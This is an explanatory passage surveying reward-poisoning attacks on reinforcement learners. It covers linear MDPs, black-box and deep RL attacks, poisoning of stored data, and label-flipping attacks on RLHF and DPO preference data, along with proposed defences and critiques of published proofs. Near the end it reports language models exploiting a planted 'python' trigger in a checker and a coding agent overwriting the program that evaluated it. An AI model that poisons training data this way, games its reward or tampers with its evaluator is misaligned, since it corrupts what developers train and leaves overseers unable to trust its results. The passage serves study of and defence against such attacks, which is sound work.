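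The proof by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues uses a modified LSVI-UCB, although they describe the learner as the standard one. The penalty in the regression is normally 1, but in their version it is 4HS√(dt) in episode t, for S states, H steps and d features. With 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and one-hot features, the penalty reaches about 894,000 after a million episodes. Even if the agent had observed the same final reward in every episode, its estimate would be only 53 percent of the true value. They prove that regret still grows more slowly than T, but at the rate T^(3/4) instead of the usual √T.

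The larger penalty is supposed to enforce the norm bound by keeping the learner's weight vector shorter than 1/(2S), which is 0.05 in this example. But feature vectors have length at most 1, so weights that short cannot represent any value above 0.05. The proof also needs the estimates for the target's actions to approach their true values, which is impossible under the bound if any of those values exceeds 0.05. The theorem's use of the norm bound depends on this step, although the argument that genuine rewards outweigh false ones does not. The bound also causes a more practical problem.

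### How low the reported rewards may go

The norm bound applies to the weights, not directly to the rewards, so it allows rewards far below 0. In the L-or-R example, both choices pay 0.3, L leads to state A with probability 0.1 and R with probability 0.9, and A pays 1. The attacker wants the agent to choose L, which is worth 0.4. With one-hot features for L, R, A and B, d is 4, so the false weights at each step can have length up to 2. The attacker has to leave L's reward at 0.3 but can report about −1.98 for R, which makes R worth −1.08, or 1.48 less than L.

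The gap test for combinatorial bandits gives −0.5 for the same environment because it assumes that no reward can fall below 0. The norm bound allows a false reward of −1.98, which an attacker cannot report when rewards are clicks or ratings. An owner of such a system who relied on the norm bound would wrongly conclude that an attacker could induce L with little corruption. In the tabular case, replacing the third constraint with the condition that every false reward lies between 0 and 1 makes the program give −0.5 as well.

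Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues seem to apply this stricter condition themselves in one place. They give an ε of −0.1 for the two-state counterexample of Rangi and colleagues, but the norm bound would let the attacker report a reward of −1 for each switch, which would make staying better than switching by at least 0.9.

They also consider a third kind of limit, a cap Δ on each change. With this cap and one-hot features, they claim to recover the threshold Δ₃ from the live attacks on Q-learning, with

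ε = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ).

This does not hold if the attacker has to leave the target's rewards alone. In a bandit (γ = 0) with a target 0.5 below the best arm and a cap of 0.3, Δ₃ is 0.25 and the formula gives the target a lead of 0.1. To get that lead, the attacker has to lower the best arm by 0.3 and raise the target by 0.3. The second constraint rules out the raise, so the target still trails by 0.2. Zhang and colleagues could allow the raise because they counted only the rounds before the learner adopted the target, whereas here it would count against the attacker in almost every round.

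### An attacker who knows only the features

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also design an attack that requires knowing the features but not the rewards or transitions. It resembles the two-stage attack on linear bandits, but the attacker must also account for the states that each action leads to.

In the first stage, the attacker invents a value function under which the target's action looks best in every relevant state. To turn these values into rewards, he subtracts the expected value of the next state, which he estimates by regression on observed transitions. Once his confidence bounds show that the target leads by a sufficient margin, he stops adjusting the false rewards and lets the learner settle on the target. Meanwhile, he records the true rewards in episodes that follow the target and uses them to estimate how much better each alternative really is.

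In the second stage, the attacker subtracts more than this advantage from the reward whenever the agent deviates. He also has to make up for the false rewards he gave the target in the first stage, but he can spread the correction over many episodes.

With a first stage of about √T episodes, the total change is at most of order

d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S T^(3/4),

ignoring logarithms. For 20 features, 5 steps and 10 states, the factor in front of T^(3/4) is 50,000. An attacker who changed every reward by the maximum of 1 would make a total change of 5T, and the bound falls below that only after 10¹⁶ episodes. The attack may be much cheaper in practice, but the theorem does not establish this.

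The theorem also has demanding conditions:

- The attacker works with a set of states that the agent cannot leave, whatever it does.
- The learner belongs to one family of algorithms, which estimate the transitions and plan optimistically.
- The first stage succeeds quickly, and the second-stage program has a solution with a large enough margin.
- A suitable schedule of corrections exists.
- The learner's regret in the second stage stays within a stated bound, despite the false rewards it remembers from the first.

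The last condition covers much of what such a proof would have to show. Wang and colleagues prove a corresponding result for LinUCB, whereas Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume it. If either stage fails, their algorithm returns "non-attackable", but they note that a different attack might still work.

In this version, all reported rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the proof handles that limit incorrectly. When a penalty would push a reward below 0, the attacker reports 0 instead. The proof assumes this can only lower the reported reward, but replacing a negative number with 0 raises it. In the L-or-R example, the second-stage program allows a penalty of 2 for R and, once the estimates are accurate, predicts a lead of 1.2 for L. The attacker cannot report 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, so he reports 0, and R stays 0.5 ahead. A positive result from the program therefore doesn't guarantee success unless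 the penalized rewards also stay within the range.

### Experiments with learned features

Few practical tasks come with features that make them linear. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features for which the rewards and transitions are approximately linear. They applied it to four standard tasks and chose a target for each. The targets were for the simulated runner Half-Cheetah to run backwards, the car in Mountain Car to climb the wrong hill, a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright, and the agent in the grid world FrozenLake to fail to reach its goal. For the first three, they obtained the target policy by training an agent on a modified reward function.

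CTRL finds different features each time it runs, and the sign of ε can change from run to run. The researchers reran CTRL until they had 100 sets of features classed as vulnerable and 100 classed as robust for each task. They then ran the white-box attack on each set for up to 20,000 episodes and checked how the agent behaved.

| Task | Vulnerable: attack succeeded | Robust: attack failed |
|---|---|---|
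| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |

The program predicted the outcome well, although the attack still succeeded in 7 to 12 percent of the cases classed as robust. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the long run and does not rule out attacks that change the rewards a lot. Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones, because an attack built from a program with no good solution may fail where a different attack would work.

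The criteria for success were also loose. An attack on Half-Cheetah counted as a success if the agent's average speed was negative, and an attack on Mountain Car did if the car's average position was left of its starting point. In FrozenLake, an agent that had learned nothing useful could miss the goal and so count as a success for the attacker.

A second measure compared the total change to the rewards with a line fitted to its early growth. The total later fell below the line in every vulnerable case and stayed above it in 92 to 100 percent of the robust ones. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe the growth in robust environments as faster than linear. That can be true only for a while, because each change is bounded and the total therefore cannot keep growing faster than linearly.

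Their plots also show the distance between the weights of the agent's policy network and those of the target policy network. This is a poor measure of behaviour, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections can change a network's weights a lot without changing its output. A shrinking distance is some evidence that the agent is adopting the target policy, but a large distance does not show that the agent behaves differently from it. The success rates in the table do not have this problem, because they depend on behaviour.

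A more basic limitation is that the verdict applies to the learned features, not to the task. Half-Cheetah is vulnerable with one set of features and robust with another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that their guarantee may not hold for the original environment, yet they conclude that the program accurately predicts attack success in that environment. The experiments support only the narrower claim that the program predicts how well this attack works on learners that use those features.

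Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues present intrinsic robustness as a complement to the usual arms race between attacks and defences. A developer could in principle choose features that make a harmful target impossible to induce with little total change to the rewards, but would need to know which target to guard against. The features would also have to describe the task accurately, since a false link between rewards can mislead the learner even without an attack.

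The verdict can also be sensitive to errors in the features. In a separate experiment on random linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers added noise to the program's inputs. With noise of 0.2 in the reward weights, the sign of ε remained correct in at least 98 percent of cases where ε had been above 0.1 or below −0.1, but in only 60 percent of those closer to 0. Noise in the transitions never changed the sign. Noise in the features, which CTRL has to estimate, often changed it, even at low levels.

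## Attackers who know neither the environment nor the learner

The black-box attacker of a linear MDP still has to know the MDP's features. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rakhsha, Zhang, Zhu and Singla consider an attacker who starts with little more than a list of the states and actions. They call their attack U2, for an unknown learner in an unknown environment. The attacker makes up for this lack of knowledge by experimenting on some of the victims.

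### Experimenting on the early learners

In U2, L learners train one after another in the same environment, for T steps each. The learners could be virtual assistants that each adapt to a different user. The attacker uses the early learners to explore the environment and then attacks the rest.

While exploring, the attacker replaces every reward with a coin flip between 0 and 1, whatever the learner does. All policies then have the same expected return, but a learner that reliably finds good policies still has to try every action in every state. To prove this, Rakhsha, Zhang, Zhu and Singla compare the coin-flip environment with two others, in which one action in one state has a slightly higher or slightly lower average reward than the rest. A learner that seldom tried this action would see almost the same data in all three environments and would choose the same policy, which would be a bad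 choice in at least one of them.

Suppose the learner finds a policy within α of the best one, except with probability β. With probability at least 1 − δ, it then takes action a in state s at least

(g²/α²) × 0.02ℓ² / [ln(8/δ) + 1.34ℓ] times, where ℓ = ln(δ/4β)

and g is the smallest share of time that any policy taking a in s spends there. With g = 0.1, α = 0.01, β = 0.000001 and δ = 1/2, the formula guarantees about 15 observations from each learner. This part of the attack also has an honest use, because it lets any no-regret learner gather data for tasks that nobody has defined yet.

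After each learner, the attacker works out which environments are consistent with his data. If he knew the true one, he could use the formula for the cheapest attack on a reward table that leaves the target's own rewards alone. With discounted rewards, the penalty is

Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ(s), or 0 if this is negative.

Q and V are values under the target policy, and μ(s) is the share of time spent in s by the policy that takes a there and otherwise follows the target. U2 uses the highest Q, the lowest V and the lowest μ among the plausible environments, so the penalty is large enough in all of them. The attacker stops exploring once he is sure that no penalty exceeds the best one by more than a margin m, which he chooses in advance.

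The cost, averaged over all the steps of all the learners, includes a penalty λ for each step off the target. With high probability, it is at most

(k/L) × (a bound on the cost of an exploration step) + (largest optimal penalty + λ + m) × (a bound on the share of steps off the target),

where k, the limit on the number of learners used for exploration, grows only like log L. The matching bound for an attacker who knows the environment has only the second term, without m. The first term vanishes as the number of learners grows, and the second vanishes as each learner trains for longer.

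The paper's description of this as not much worse than the best white-box attack holds only for very large numbers of observations. One example is an environment with five states, two actions, γ = 0.9, mean rewards spanning a range of 1 and noise of σ = 1. With a million learners, a failure probability p of 0.05 and m = 0.1, the stopping rule requires at least 2.5 billion observations of every action in every state. A million learners taking 10,000 steps each would not produce enough observations for all ten state-action pairs. Even m = 1, equal to the whole range of mean rewards, requires about 25 million observations of each pair.

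The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state, and k grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the smallest share of time any policy spends in any state. An attacker who has watched other agents train can skip the exploration. U2 does not work against a single learner, which would spend its whole run on coin flips. The black-box attack of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues instead explores and attacks within one run, and Rangi and colleagues avoid exploration by using larger penalties.

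### Making deep reinforcement learning fail

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values with neural networks, which can handle states such as a robot's joint angles. An attacker can no longer list the states or solve for the best penalties exactly, and the popular algorithms have no regret guarantees. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Xu, Zeng and Singh, instead assumes that in any fixed environment, the learner usually finds a nearly optimal policy, and its actions during training differ from the best policy's by at most a small average distance δ.

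The attacker can exploit this by choosing a false reward function and keeping it throughout training. The agent then learns in an ordinary environment with different rewards, which Xu, Zeng and Singh call an adversarial MDP. The fixed attacks on reward tables work the same way, but in those the attacker could compute the smallest change that would succeed. Here he knows neither the rewards nor the transitions, so he subtracts a constant by a simple rule.

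His aim is also weaker. He wants the agent to perform badly and does not care which bad policy it learns, whereas the attackers of earlier sections had to produce a particular one. He starts from a random policy and uses it in one of two ways:

- In the action evasion attack, he penalises actions close to the random policy's action, so the agent learns to avoid them.
- In the action inducing attack, he penalises actions far from the random policy's action, so the agent learns to imitate it.

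Suppose a maze has ten crossroads with four directions each, and only one direction at each crossroads leads to the exit. A random policy picks the right direction at least once with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. An agent that learns to avoid the right direction never gets out. In an open room, an agent taught to avoid certain moves could take another route with little loss, so teaching it to move at random does more damage.

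Once the agent has learned to avoid the penalties, the attacker rarely has to change a reward. With a discrete set of actions, he changes at most a share δ + p of the rewards on average, where p is now the probability that the learner fails to learn as assumed. This bound is weaker than the o(T) bounds for no-regret learners because δ and p are constants, so the limit on the total number of changed rewards grows in proportion to T.

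Xu, Zeng and Singh attacked TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC), another algorithm for continuous actions, as each trained for 600,000 steps to control a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They capped the share of steps on which the attacker could change a reward. The table gives the score of the best policy found at any point in training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, SAC scored 3,496 and TD3 3,502.

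| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random steps | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random steps | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

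Action evasion ruined both learners by changing the rewards on 12,000 of the 600,000 steps. Action inducing did less damage with 2 percent of the steps than with 1 percent, probably because the results varied widely from run to run. Each change was 25, which is large given that the best policy earns about 4 per step.

The attacks usually worked against variants of DQN on four small control tasks. They failed against one variant, dueling DQN, in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. Xu, Zeng and Singh suggest that their assumption about the learner may not hold there.

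They also attacked proximal policy optimization (PPO) on a simulated swimmer, under a limit on the size of the changes instead of their number. Action evasion cut the average reward per episode during training from 30.1 to 14.8. The earlier attack from *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* cut it only to 25.5, although it used knowledge of the learning algorithm and took 52 times as long to compute. When the attacker penalised the actions of an expert policy instead of a random one, the average fell to −2.2, but a black-box attacker would not normally have an expert policy.

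The strength of the attack matters when researchers test a defence. Some have tested a robust algorithm by reversing the sign of rewards. This attack is weak when the attacker can change only 1 percent of the steps, because it alters the reward at every step and reaches the limit almost immediately. On Hopper, TD3 still scored 3,157 under this attack and SAC scored 3,521. A defence that withstands reward reversal may therefore fail against action evasion.

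### Installing a chosen policy

Xu, Zeng and Singh list inducing a target policy among the things their attacks cannot do. With discrete actions, however, the action inducing attack already penalises every action except the random policy's. If the attacker replaces the random policy with one he has chosen, he has a targeted attack. Xu and Singh use this penalty in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and extend it to continuous actions by subtracting

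Δ × d(a, π†(s)),

where d is the distance between the agent's action and the target's, divided by the largest possible distance. An action halfway across the range from the target's costs Δ/2. They call this the adaptive target attack, but it is non-adaptive in the sense used for Q-learning, because the penalty does not depend on the learner's estimates.

An agent that deviates once and then returns to the target pays the penalty once. The target is therefore an optimal policy under the false rewards exactly when

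Δ × d(a, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) − V(s) for every state and action,

with Q and V again the true values under the target policy. In the corridor of three states, Δ has to be at least 1.8, the same as the cut for an attacker who knew the environment. A black-box attacker cannot calculate the right-hand side, so he has to guess Δ. In some experiments with a small Δ, the agent came no closer to the target than it did without an attack.

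The expected total change is at most (δ + p)ΔT, where δ and p now describe how well the agent learns in the false environment. With Δ = 50, δ + p = 0.1 and 600,000 steps, the bound is 3 million, or 5 per step. Xu and Singh used Δ = 50 on the simulated runner HalfCheetah, where a very good policy earns about 12 per step. The bound depends on assuming that agents learn well in the false environment, which is most of what a proof of success would have to establish.

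They compared the adaptive target attack with two simpler ones. The greedy attack also rewards the agent for taking the target's action, so the attacker has to change every reward. An attacker with a fixed budget soon runs out, and the true rewards then contradict the false ones at every step. After the adaptive target attack, the agent mostly takes actions close to the target's, whose rewards the attacker had changed little, so it can take a long time to discover that other actions have become worthwhile.

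The neighbourhood attack is the same as the action inducing attack, and applies a fixed penalty to actions outside a certain radius of the target's action. If the radius is small, the agent has trouble finding the actions inside it, because all actions outside receive the same penalty. A large radius lets the agent choose an action quite different from the target's. A penalty that grows with distance avoids both problems, and the adaptive target attack brought the agents closer to the target than either alternative did with the same budget.

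The experiments used a DQN variant on Mountain Car and TD3 on HalfCheetah, with random, mediocre and expert policies as targets. Xu and Singh obtained the mediocre and expert targets by training agents in the same environment, which the attacker is not supposed to know. An expert policy is also an easy target, since an agent that learns well may end up close to it without any attack. They measured success by the average distance from the target's actions during training, which can be small even if the agent ignores the target in the one state where the choice of action matters.

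Some attackers develop an attack against a learner they know and then use it against learners they do not. Wu and colleagues describe one such attack, TEPA, which targets the transitions. Their survey also covers MARNet, which attacks teams of cooperating agents by combining false rewards, altered actions and hidden triggers. The agents behave normally until a trigger appears, so an owner who tests only their usual performance would not notice the attack.

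### Poisoning stored data

An agent that learns from stored data cannot test actions itself, so current algorithms for this setting avoid actions that the data do not cover. This approach, called pessimism, also limits what false rewards can do, because an attacker who changes only the rewards cannot remove good behaviour from the data or add examples of the behaviour they want. Ma and colleagues attacked a learner that did not use pessimism.

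*COPA* (2022) certifies policies that agents learn from stored data that may be poisoned. It was among the works that left open how to poison stored data without knowing the learning algorithm. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) proposed the policy contrast attack as an answer in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker has the whole dataset and runs his own learning algorithm, which can differ from the victim's.

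1. He reverses the sign of every reward and trains on the result, which gives him a policy that performs badly but stays within the data.
2. He trains a series of good policies, five in the experiments, lowering the rewards around those he has already found so that each run finds a different one.
3. He raises the reward of every record whose action is close to the bad policy's. The increase is largest for an exact match and shrinks to zero at a set distance.
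4. He replaces the reward with a fixed low number if the action is close to a good policy's. Where the two rules conflict, he raises the reward.

The attack lowers performance but does not let the attacker choose the policy the agent learns, because the bad policy is derived from the data. An attacker could substitute a target policy of their own, but a pessimistic learner would probably not learn it unless the data contained similar behaviour.

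Xu and colleagues tested the attack on the algorithms TD3+BC, IQL and CQL, using datasets from the standard D4RL collection. They limited each change to twice the largest reward, and the total change to the amount needed to reverse the sign of 30 percent of the rewards. The "adapted" column shows the more damaging of two attacks they adapted from online learning. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy, "replay" data from the training history of such a policy, and "mixed" data from both a mediocre and an expert policy.

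| Data and learner | No attack | All signs reversed | 30% reversed | Adapted | Policy contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah mixed, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 13.1 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 76.2 |
| Hopper mixed, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 16.9 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| HalfCheetah replay, IQL | 44.3 | 1.1 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 37.8 |
| Walker2D medium, CQL | 81.8 | 67.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 73.1 |
| Walker2D replay, IQL | 80.2 | −0.2 | 78.7 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
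| Hopper replay, CQL | 85.2 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 19.2 | 30.3 |

The policy contrast attack reduced the average score from 81.4 to 55.2 and was the most damaging limited attack in four of the six cases. In the other two, an adapted attack did more damage, by a wide margin on the HalfCheetah replay data. An attacker who always picked the better of the two adapted attacks would have reduced the average to 50.9, but could not have known in advance which to pick.

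The Walker2D medium data show how much pessimism can protect a learner. With every reward reversed, CQL still scored 67.7, compared with 81.8 on the true rewards. All the records came from one mediocre policy, so a learner that stayed close to them could not do much worse. The replay data contain a wider range of behaviour, including the early mistakes of an agent in training, and reversing all their rewards reduced the scores to almost nothing.

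### Noticing false rewards during deep training

Several of these attacks would be easy to spot if the owner knew what normal rewards look like. Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 at every step, so a penalty of 3 produces a reward of −4, which never occurs naturally. Hopper's rewards vary, but a sudden drop of 25 stands out because even good policies average only about 4 per step. The policy contrast attack writes the same low number into every record near a good policy. Thousands of identical values would be suspicious among a simulated robot's continuous rewards, though the attacker could hide them by adding a little noise.

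These checks are less useful when people provide the rewards, because there may be no fixed range or formula to compare the rewards with. Testing whether an action's rewards change over time, as in a bandit, is also difficult when the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice. This test would again miss false rewards that stay fixed from the first step.

The defence of Banihashem and colleagues does not work in this setting either. It relies on finding policies that score below the target policy by exactly the attacker's margin, and an attacker who subtracts a rough guess of 25 or 50 from the reward usually doesn't produce that pattern.

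Xu, Zeng and Singh propose that a deep learner treat possible tampering as an additional source of uncertainty. It would then keep testing promising actions after a few bad rewards, so an attacker would have to falsify many more rewards. Researchers had already used this idea for tabular learning in small environments, but Xu, Zeng and Singh leave its extension to neural networks for future work.

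Wu and colleagues' 2025 survey lists adversarial training, detection and distillation among the defences for deep reinforcement learning. A defence against false observations may not help against reward poisoning. For example, an agent that trains on disturbed camera images still learns from its rewards which actions are good.

The choice of algorithm can affect performance on poisoned data even without a special defence. Xu and colleagues trained four algorithms on the same poisoned Hopper data, and AWAC performed much better than TD3+BC, CQL and ReBRAC. They tested this on only one dataset, so AWAC may not have the same advantage on others.

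## Poisoned preference data in the training of language models

The rewards used to train a language model often come from people rather than from a formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. An attacker can poison the reward by reversing some of these labels.

Theoretical work usually models this training as a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, the whole answer is the action, and the answer does not affect the next prompt. The model writes its answer piece by piece, but the environment does not respond until the answer is complete, and the annotator judges only the finished text. The attacker therefore has no later rewards to outweigh, unlike the attacker in the corridor.

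### From labels to a policy

The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into rewards. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers y to z with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The difference between two rewards is thus the log-odds of the preference. RLHF fits a reward function to the labels and then looks for the policy π that maximises

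(expected reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it. A larger β penalizes this movement more heavily. The best policy is π_ref with the probability of each answer multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 80 percent of the labels for a prompt rank answer X above answer Y. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If an attacker flips a quarter of all the labels, choosing only labels that ranked X higher, the share ranking X higher falls to 55 percent and the log-odds fall to about 0.20. The table shows what the model learns if it originally gave each answer half the time.

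| Labels flipped | Labels preferring X | Log-odds | Model gives X, β = 1 | Model gives X, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% |
| 25%, at random | 65% | 0.62 | 65% | 99.8% |
| 25%, all favouring X | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 35%, all favouring X | 45% | −0.20 | 45% | 12% |

When β is small, small differences in reward have a large effect on the model's behavior. The attack has little effect until the majority preference in the labels is close to changing, and then the model's behavior switches almost completely. Random label errors do much less harm than errors chosen by an attacker, and cannot reverse the preference unless they affect more than half the labels.

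If 80 percent of the labels favor response X over response Y, an attacker has to flip more than 30 percent of them to reverse the preference, so the number of flips grows with the dataset. Adding comparisons takes about twice as many changes, since outvoting a majority of 80 to 20 requires more than 60 new votes for Y. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a proof that the number of added comparisons has to grow in proportion to the original dataset. Attacks on live bandits need fewer changes because the learner stops pulling arms that the attacker has made look bad, whereas stored comparisons stay in the dataset.

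The comparisons relevant to an attack may still be a small part of the dataset. If only 1,000 of a million comparisons concern the attacker's topic, and the model learns nothing about that topic from the others, the attacker needs to flip slightly more than 300.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Datasets usually contain few labels for any one pair of answers, so the model has to generalise from similar pairs. A flipped label therefore also affects prompts that the attacker never touched. In 2023, before there was a theory of such attacks, the RankPoison attack exploited this by flipping selected labels so that a model learned to write longer answers.

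*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward function. This works because the formula for the best policy gives the reward difference between two answers in terms of their probabilities under the new and old policies. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy to fit the labels.

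The attacker in this paper sees the whole dataset and knows how the learner turns prompts and answers into features. He can flip preference labels but cannot edit the texts or add comparisons. He wants to bring the trained policy close to a target policy with as few flips as possible. The policy is log-linear. It gives answer y to prompt x a score ψ(x, y) · θ, where ψ(x, y) is the feature vector and θ is the vector of learned weights, and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

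Training stops where the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is zero. For a log-linear policy, flipping one label changes the gradient by exactly

β × (features of the preferred answer − features of the other answer),

whatever the current weights are. If the label agrees with the policy to the extent σ(z), its pull on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(z) before the flip and to σ(z) in the opposite direction afterwards. The two always add up to 1. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training begins.

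Suppose 80 of 100 labels favour X over Y, a single feature equals ½ for X and −½ for Y, and β is 1. At a policy that gives X with probability p, the gradient is 100p − 80, which is zero at 80 percent. At the target of 55 percent, the gradient is −25. Flipping a label that favours X adds 1, so the attacker needs 25 flips to bring the gradient to zero at the target, the same number as before.

With hundreds of features, the flips have effects in different directions, and the attacker has to find a set whose effects add up to the required vector. Each label is either flipped or not, so the problem is related to subset-sum, and even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard. The paper therefore assumes that one exists and gives two ways to search for it. The first turns the problem into a search for a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid of vectors, and adds a penalty for every flip.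 The second greedily picks, at each step, the flip most closely aligned with the remaining required change.

The paper proves that each method finds the right labels under certain conditions. For the greedy method, the effects of different flips must not be too similar in direction. It also proves that some attacks are impossible. If g is the length of the required change, B the largest effect of any flip, and μ the greatest similarity between the directions of two flips, then no attack with K flips can succeed exactly when

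g² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1)).

Two sets of 401 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, one chosen to be diverse and one chosen at random, have similarities of μ = 0.263 and μ = 0.807. With B = 1, ten flips can change the gradient by at most 5.8 in the diverse set and 9.1 in the random set. Diverse comparisons make it harder for a few flips to add up to a large change, but they also make it easier for the greedy method to tell the flips apart, and it recovered more of the ten correct labels in the diverse set.

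In the smallest test on real data, both methods found all seven labels to flip among 50 comparisons. Retraining on the altered labels moved the policy 0.224 away from the clean one, measured by the sum of absolute differences in probability. The reported distance from the target was about 0.012.

The researchers created the targets by first choosing which labels to flip, then calculating the policy those flips would produce. The tests therefore show that the methods can recover a solution known to exist, but not that an attacker could reach a harmful policy they chose themselves. The figure of 0.012 is also weak evidence, because in the lattice method's tests the distance from the target changed little even when the method picked the wrong labels. The learner also adjusted only a layer of weights on top of fixed text features. In a full neural network, the effect of a flip changes during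 training, so the attacker cannot calculate it in advance.

The problem is easier if every pair has many labels, because the attacker can then choose what share of them to flip. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, treat this share as a continuous number. The smallest attack is then the solution of a convex program, as is the smallest change to a stored reward table. They assume that the attacker is an annotator who controls only the labels and that the learner's reward function is a weighted sum of features.

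Many patterns of label flips lead to the same reward function. If the two answers in one kind of pair differ by 1 on some feature, and those in another kind differ by 2, then ten flips on the first kind have the same effect as five on the second. Kusaka and colleagues use this to turn any existing label-flipping attack into a version that needs no more flips and often fewer. The reduction is largest when the dataset has far more comparisons than features, as is common with language models. Their guarantees assume that the learner has exact preference probabilities, but a real dataset has a limited number of labels and can only approximate them.

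### Removing the most influential pairs

The same calculation suggests a defence. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the direction of its feature difference but leaves the length of that difference unchanged, so a defender can tell how much a flip would matter without knowing whether the labels were flipped. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes that the learner delete the K pairs with the largest differences, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

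They tested both on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford dataset and flipped 30 percent of them. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest differences, the KL divergence between the clean policy and the trained one was 0.155 for ordinary DPO. For comparison, the change from 80 to 55 percent in the two-answer example is a divergence of 0.14. Deletion reduced the divergence for DPO to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064.

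These are the best possible conditions for deletion, because the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the learner removes. The greedy attack chooses flips by direction as well as size. Yang and colleagues defended against it by combining deletion with a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values. The divergence was 0.1176, compared with 0.1296 for the penalty alone. Deletion would achieve nothing in the two-answer example, because all pairs there have the same difference.

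Their guarantee does not show that deletion helps either. In ordinary DPO, K flips can change the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest effects, divided by the number of pairs. The explicit bound for deletion adds two more terms to this one. The first two terms together cover the loss of honest data, and the third covers the flips that are not deleted. The bound for deletion is therefore always larger than the bound for ordinary DPO, although deleting honest pairs may do much less harm than the bound allows. In the experiments, the defences sometimes did more harm than the attack when the attacker flipped few labels. The defender also has to guess K, much as the agent of Banihashem and colleagues had to guess the attacker's margin.

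### Errors in automatic checkers

Developers increasingly replace annotators with programs that compare an answer with a key or run code against tests, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These checkers can still give false rewards, since they can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format or accept incorrect code that happens to pass the tests.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a checker by two numbers, the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects. If errors depend on nothing else, a correct answer earns more than a wrong one by

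J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected).

With both shares at 25 percent, J is 0.5, so being right is still an advantage, but half as large. The random flips in the table had the same effect, moving 80 percent halfway towards 50. Cai and colleagues use the two rates to correct the training signal, which improved reasoning under both artificial and real errors.

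Experiments broadly agree with this calculation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one, the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02 percent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.85 percent after training without errors. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30 percent reversed, where J is still 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee success.

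Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent after training with an accurate checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the advantage was too small. The researchers planted this error, so the experiment differs from reward poisoning mainly in its purpose.

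Checkers that are too lenient can cause the same problem without a planted word. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every output. One lenient checker lowered the true reward in every run, and a second did more damage.

Occasional accurate checks may not be enough. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, preventing collapse required an accurate checker on every second training step, and even then the model still produced the trigger. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) instead uses audits of some answers to correct the direction of training, and derives conditions under which this reduces the exploitation of errors and improves correctness.

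### Agents that use tools

A coding agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests and edits again. Its earlier actions affect what it sees at each step, so the contextual bandit no longer describes its training. Some of its actions can also change the source of the reward. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. One model ended up overwriting the program in 99.9 percent of cases and solved only 1.2 percent of the tasks.

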